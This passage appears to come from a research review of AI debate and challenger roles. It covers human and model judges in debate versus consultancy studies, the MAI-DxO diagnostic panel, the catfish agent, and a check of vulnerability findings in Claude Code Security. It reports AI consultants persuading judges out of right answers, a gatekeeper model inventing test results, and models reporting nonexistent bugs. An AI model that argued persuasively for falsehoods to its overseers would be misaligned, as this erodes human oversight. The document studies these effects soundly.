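Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but their data do not establish this. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one about the same technology, and 52 (58.4%) answered correctly. The researchers compared this score with guessing, which would produce a score at least that far from 50% about 14% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests they had run raised the p-value from about 0.14 to 1.0, the maximum.

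A p-value of 1.0 does not prove that nothing carried over, because the plausible range for the true score, 49% to 67%, includes both no effect and a large one. The researchers point out that the 58.4% score on the related question is close to the 57.6% that people scored on the question they had read about. But the plausible difference ranges from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so most of the original gain could have been lost.

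### Model judges on the same questions

The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate, % | After the debate, % | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant at the 5% level. Claude did no better with a consultant, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

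In Claude's case, much of the contrast that the paper's title draws between people and models comes from a difference in starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 17 of its 162 right answers, a damage rate of 10.5%, the same as for the 92 people. It corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers, or 18%, compared with 35% for the people. If the people had started at Claude's accuracy of 85.3% and kept their own damage and correction rates, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. Gemma is different because its 25-point drop from 72% requires a far higher damage rate.

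The researchers tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold a true or a false belief about each technology, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps to a false belief may just be following the instruction. The debater's advantage over these judges may also have been too small, and the size of that advantage mattered in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

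### Why earlier experiments disagreed

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers two-option questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with 90 seconds to search the story. In some rounds, workers also saw short extracts that a paid writer had picked to support each answer. In others, they saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts raised accuracy, and workers did best when they saw them without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments.

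The two arguments had not responded to each other, so the researchers next added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected 16 strong judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also saw the arguments and 72.2% for those who saw the rebuttals too. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

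Changing the incentives had a clearer effect. When the payment rules made abstaining the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure, wrong answers fell from 17–21% to 13–14%, with or without arguments, but judges gave no answer to 20–26% of questions.

Two years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) drew questions from the same collection of stories and found a large benefit from debate. The human judges could not see the story at all. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read it argued for opposing answers over three rounds. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Judges were right 60% of the time from the question alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who read the whole story reach about 89% on questions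 of this kind.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results, and the most convincing is how much information was hidden from the judges. Parrish and colleagues let judges search the story, so an argument could add little except an interpretation of text they could check themselves. Judges in the 2024 experiment saw only the quoted parts of the story. The consultant could quote it too, so the quotations and a one-sided argument may explain the first 18 points of the improvement, and the last 10 are a better measure of what opposition added. Participants in the 2026 experiment had no text hidden from them, but they were in a similar position because they knew little about the technologies and could not look them up.

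Hiding information from the judge does not make debate useful if the debaters are weak. Khan and colleagues note that an earlier study by Michael and colleagues also hid the story and found no benefit from debate between models. In their own experiment, a second model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

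Low starting accuracy also leaves more room for improvement. Judges who saw no arguments in the two-turn experiment were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 60% in the hidden-story experiment and 41.3% in the technology debates. If judges starting at 74.8% switched from wrong to right answers, and from right to wrong, at the same rates as the 92 technology readers, a debate would add only about 1 percentage point, which a study with 16 judges would be unlikely to detect.

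Debate length is the weakest of these explanations. The experiments that found a benefit used three rounds, and those that found none used one or two. But the second round in the 2022 experiment did not help, and judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests needed only the critic's opening objection. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) likewise found that model judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

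In the same experiment, judges were right on 56.7% of hard questions with one consultant, 62.0% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing both sides, which may matter more than length. The exchange between the two sides added little or nothing.

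The large benefit in the hidden-story experiment also depends on the program that checks quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would be unable to tell.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

A reader who sees only one explanation has little protection if it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a second, opposing explanation helps. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, from a collection written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a paragraph in which ChatGPT explained whether the claim was true, both the passages and that paragraph, or two paragraphs in which ChatGPT argued for and against the claim.

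ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates those claims from the rest:

| What readers saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right, % | Accuracy where it was wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for and against | 73 | 56 |

A wrong explanation left readers less accurate than no help at all. Adding the opposing explanation raised accuracy on those claims by 21 points, but it cost 14 points where the single explanation had been right. If q is the share of claims that the model gets right, showing both sides gives the higher accuracy only when

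21(1 − q) > 14q

which means that q must be below 60%. ChatGPT was well above that. Readers were right 74% of the time with one explanation, and the figures in the table imply about 69% with two.

The second explanation could mislead readers, as it did with the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation in favour repeated "third" and attributed it to Wikipedia, and some readers believed it. Other cases were easier because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. Readers noted that both explanations supported the same answer in 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions. Newer models may provide this clue less often, since GPT-5 never dropped its assigned side in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

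People who read the two explanations judged claims no more accurately than people who read the Wikipedia passages, who were right 73% of the time overall. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation. Si and colleagues conclude that reading the sources is slower but more reliable.

### Judges who already have a view

People often already have opinions on the subject they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as whether cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. In one version, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the participant could question them. In the other,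 a single consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. Each version ran for 448 sessions.

Judges' overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views gained 6.9 percentage points from debate and lost 7.5 from consultancy, while sceptics gained 7.0 from debate and 5.0 from consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the paper's text reports that this difference was not significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

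The counts from this study and the technology debates show where the advantage of debate came from:

| Study and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 77% |
| Technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 48% |
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 75% |
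| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 60% |

In both studies, people kept more of their right answers after a debate than after a consultancy, but they corrected no more of their errors. In the COVID-19 study, people who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Having an opponent in every session offers some protection against being talked out of a right answer.

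The value of this protection depends on how often an unopposed adviser would be wrong. In the COVID-19 study, consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time by design. Final accuracy was 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, so consultancy would match debate's 70.1% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Above that level, people would do better with a single adviser. This threshold is close to the 60% from the fact-checking experiment, and it suggests that a forced opponent helps people most when they have good reason to doubt the model.

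People were harder to correct when they were confident in their first answer. With debate, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 62% of the time if their initial confidence was below 40%, but 33% of the time if it was above 70%. Final confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than their score after consultancies.

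These measures record what people decide, but not whether they read the side they disagree with. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 40 students as they explored issues such as universal basic income and colonising space. Each student used two systems. In one, GPT-4 played several characters who took turns debating the issue. The other was a search tool that listed arguments for and against in two columns.

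The researchers divided the reading time on each side by the number of characters on that side, then calculated the share that went to opposing views. For example, if a student spends 40 seconds on two characters who disagree with them and 90 seconds on three who agree, they spend 20 seconds per opposing character and 30 per agreeing one. The share is 20 / (20 + 30), or 0.4.

The debates did not significantly increase this share compared with the search tool, and they did not move students further from their original opinions. The more familiar students were with a topic, the less the debates drew them to the opposing side. Interviews suggested they lost interest when later rounds brought weaker material. Students whose questionnaire answers indicated strong confirmation bias generally read less of the opposing side, but the debates reduced that effect.

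Both systems showed both sides, so the experiment doesn't measure how either compares with showing only one. Shi and colleagues removed a feature that grounded the characters' arguments in web sources, because it slowed the system down. The students therefore lacked the kind of checkable evidence that judges had in the hidden-story experiment, and some raised concerns about invented facts.

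## Built-in challengers in medical diagnosis and software security

In some practical work, a blood test or a run of a program can settle an objection that would otherwise depend on a judge's opinion. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO combines a built-in challenger with tests of this kind. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe it, one language model plays a panel of five doctors:

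- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart.
- Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate, pointing out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposing tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

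The panel then agrees to ask the patient questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. The same model plays every role, so no separate judge weighs the objection.

### From an objection to the next test

In one published case, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs. The panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells build up in the tissues, second and lymphoma third.

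Dr. Challenger objected that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third.

In the next round, the panel ordered a tissue biopsy, a genetic test and X-rays of the leg bones. Dr. Challenger pointed out that the biopsy might suggest lymphoma, but that the X-rays would still help because lymphoma seldom causes the bone changes seen in Erdheim-Chester disease. The results all fitted Erdheim-Chester, which was the right diagnosis.

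The patient in this exercise was a written case. Another model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel asked for it. If the file lacked a result, the gatekeeper made up one that fitted the case. In this example, it made up the IgG4 level, the X-rays and most of the biopsy report. Physicians who reviewed 508 gatekeeper responses found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper's file included the diagnosis, so its invented results may have been less misleading than tests on real patients.

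### MAI-DxO against the same model and physicians

The benchmark, SDBench, has 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. The costs are estimated US prices for visits and tests. All the AI results in the table use OpenAI's o3.

| | Accuracy, % | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
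| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| Physicians, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9 | $2,963 |

Without a budget, the panel diagnosed about ten more cases correctly than o3 alone, but this gain was not statistically significant. The panel also cost 40% less, which was a significant difference. Combining several panels raised accuracy significantly over o3 alone. However, the extra attempts may explain much of this gain, because Nori and colleagues did not combine several runs of o3 alone for comparison.

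The 21 physicians were general practitioners and hospital generalists, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In their normal work, they could have consulted references or sent such patients to specialists.

Nori and colleagues report no run without Dr. Challenger, so its effect is unknown. They varied the budget, whether the panel could order tests, and whether it requested them one at a time or in batches. The model working alone had only a short prompt telling it to ask questions, order tests and diagnose. Any part of the longer MAI-DxO procedure could therefore have caused the improvement, including a final step in which the panel is asked whether it is sure.

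When the researchers read cases on which the two methods disagreed, they found that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its first idea, while o3 alone seemed to stick with its own. They credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger, though their main example better supports the role of Dr. Hypothesis. In that case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, the panel asked the patient about it, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 suggested antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431.

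The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. A role that keeps proposing alternative diseases might do more harm to healthy patients than to people with rare illnesses.

Microsoft published further results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The comparison again did not include specialist teams. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians at a hospital in Boston.

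Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that performance depended strongly on the underlying model and that the panel procedure brought only limited gains on emergency cases. The system's lead over physicians on those cases therefore came mostly from the model.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a case from the new paper. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. As with the hand sanitiser case, the challenger's contribution can't be separated from the rest of the panel's.

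### The catfish agent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, tested a group of models on medical questions with and without a challenger. The challenger, an extra model called the catfish agent, is meant to prevent "silent agreement", in which the group settles on an answer without discussing it. Its name comes from a story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving.

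A moderator model first rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. The catfish agent's part depends on the rating:

- **Basic:** The moderator answers alone. The catfish agent reviews the reasoning and comments if it finds a serious problem.
- **Intermediate:** Several expert models discuss the question. The moderator gives the catfish agent a medical specialty, and it objects when the group seems to be agreeing too easily.
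- **Advanced:** Several teams work in turn, each revising the previous team's report. The catfish agent moves between them and chooses its own specialty.

The catfish agent objects more forcefully when the group agrees quickly and uncritically. A mild objection asks the group to consider other possibilities, while a strong one challenges its reasoning directly. The moderator makes the final decision. The catfish agent is instructed to look for weak agreement, but it can decide not to intervene, as it does at one point in a published example.

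In one basic case, a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant had chest pain and trouble breathing, probably from a blood clot in the lung. The moderator chose a CT scan. The catfish agent objected that the radiation could harm the fetus and suggested a lung scan that usually exposes the fetus to less radiation. The moderator switched to that scan, which was correct according to the answer key. In another basic case, the moderator kept a wrong answer despite a useful objection. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the catfish agent led the moderator to abandon a right answer.

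Wang and colleagues tested the system on the hard questions from nine medical datasets. With o3-mini in every role, it averaged 45.2%, compared with 28.0% for o3-mini alone. With GPT-4o, it averaged 32.8%, compared with 25.3% for a majority vote over step-by-step answers. Almost half of that lead came from one dataset, PubMedQA, where the system scored 37% and the vote scored 6%. They do not compare how much computation the two methods used, so the vote may have needed much less.

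Using hard questions also favours any method that changes answers. GPT-4o alone got only 18% of them right, so even a check that was four times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one would raise accuracy. The same check would lower accuracy on ordinary medical questions, which models mostly answer correctly.

On three sets of questions about medical images, the system scored 34%, 58% and 50%, compared with 28%, 54% and 48% for the best earlier method on each. Each set had only 50 questions, so the system answered just three, two and one more correctly.

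### Removing the catfish

Wang and colleagues measured the catfish agent's own contribution on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using GPT-4o in every role. The silent rate covers only questions that the moderator rated intermediate.

| Version | Accuracy, % | Intermediate questions | Silent rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catfish agent | 36 | 34 | 61.8 |
| Catfish agent advises the moderator only | 39 | 33 | 51.5 |
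| Catfish agent joins the teams only | 44 | 30 | 33.3 |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45 | 43 | 23.3 |
| Both, with adjusted tone | 50 | 35 | 17.1 |

Adding the complete catfish agent raised accuracy by 14 points. This is better evidence for a challenger than anything published on MAI-DxO, but it is still uncertain. The whole-number scores suggest a set of 100 questions, for which the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way. The moderator also rated between 30 and 43 questions as intermediate, depending on the version, so the challenger was not the only difference between versions.

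The extra model also added computation and another medical opinion. A fairer test would replace the catfish agent with an ordinary expert that received the same number of turns. The comparison of tones is closer to such a test because both versions include the catfish agent, but the difference was only 5 points.

It is also unclear how much silent agreement matters in itself. In MedAgents, an earlier system, silent agreement was no more common among wrong answers (61.9%) than among all MedQA answers (64.0%). In MDAgents, another earlier system, it was more common among wrong answers (68.1%) than overall (61.0%), which fits the researchers' concern better. Models may also agree quickly because a question is easy.

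### Other diagnostic systems tested without their critics

Later experiments with other systems had mixed results. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes DxChain, a system that ends with a debate between an "angel" and a "devil". The researchers added its parts one at a time and tested each version on 1,000 heart disease cases with GPT-4.1 mini. Adding the debate lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 86.3%, but it made the text of the answers more similar to the reference answers, raising one similarity score from 44.5 to 47.5. Most of the gain in accuracy came before the debate, when the planning stage raised it from 75.4% to 86.7%.

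*VeriDx* (2026) found a similar result for a check that makes a model rule out competing diseases. Removing the check mainly made the reasoning less transparent and the treatment plans worse, and had a smaller effect on diagnostic accuracy.

A critic had a larger effect in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), which tested a system for diagnosing problems on 100 cases. The system's final diagnoses scored 79.2 with a step that criticised its current explanations and 74.0 without it. If the system had always chosen the best explanation on its list, it would have scored 89.2 with the critic and 85.5 without it. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding better explanations to the list rather than choosing better among those already there.

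All three tests removed a whole step, including its computation, so they don't show whether the critic had to disagree to be useful. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes a prompt that would suit a test of this. Its devil's advocate must try to challenge every proposed diagnosis, but votes to keep any that the evidence strongly supports.

### Checking suspected flaws in software

AI tools that search programs for security flaws produce many false alarms, and each one costs a developer time. Anthropic announced Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026. ai-era's *Making Frontier Cybersecurity Capabilities Available to Defenders*, a set of notes on the announcement, describes a step in which Claude tries to prove or disprove its own findings. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a page on what appears to be the same product under a later name, describes the process in more detail:

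1. Claude reads the code, follows data between files and lists suspected flaws.
2. It examines each finding again to prove or disprove it, and filters out false alarms.
3. It rates the severity of each remaining flaw and its confidence in the finding.
4. It proposes a repair, which a person must approve.

Claude may confirm a finding in the second step, so this is not a forced counter-argument. Guidance from the security firm Trail of Bits is stricter, requiring a devil's-advocate review and proof by evidence even when a flaw seems obvious. The firm warns that language models tend to report bugs that are not there and to overrate the severity of bugs. The reviewer must first restate the suspected bug clearly. Trail of Bits says this step exposes half of false alarms, but gives no data for the figure.

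Many disputes about software are easier to judge than purely verbal ones because someone can run the program. Suppose a tool reports that a user name longer than 64 characters will overwrite other data in a program's memory. The counter-argument is that an earlier function shortens every name to 32 characters. A judge who doesn't run the program has to trace the code and may miss a route that avoids the earlier function. If the judge instead enters a 100-character name and it overwrites other data, the flaw is real, however convincing the counter-argument was.

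A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because even if the program handles the long name safely, another input or route might still cause the problem.

Some flaws also depend on what the developers intended. A test can show that a junior employee can open a salary file, but not whether the company meant to allow it. Anthropic advertises its product partly as a way to find errors in access rules and business logic, where this difficulty is common. It describes the model as reasoning about code, which doesn't establish that the product runs a test for each finding.

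Running unfamiliar code has its own risks, since the code might delete files or contact an outside server. Checkmarx, which sells competing security tools, suggests in the title of *Anthropic’s Claude Code runs code to test if it is safe* that doing so "might be a big mistake". It also reports that an earlier review feature in Claude Code caught some flaws and missed others.

Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the product, before or after the second examination. It says its research found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but that count doesn't show how many false alarms there were or how many real flaws the check rejected.

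The share of false alarms the check rejects and the share of real flaws it rejects both matter. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real, and the check rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real flaws. Developers would then receive 90 real flaws and 90 false alarms. The share of reports that are real would rise from 10% to 50%, but 10 real flaws would go unreported.

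False alarms can also return with the next scan. Pigweed's *Handling false positives*, guidance for developers on an open-source software project, recommends putting the answer to an objection in the code itself. If a routine would be unsafe only when a certain value is zero, and a developer knows that it never is, the developer should add an assertion, a line of code that checks this whenever the routine runs. Later scans can then use the assertion to avoid repeating the false alarm.
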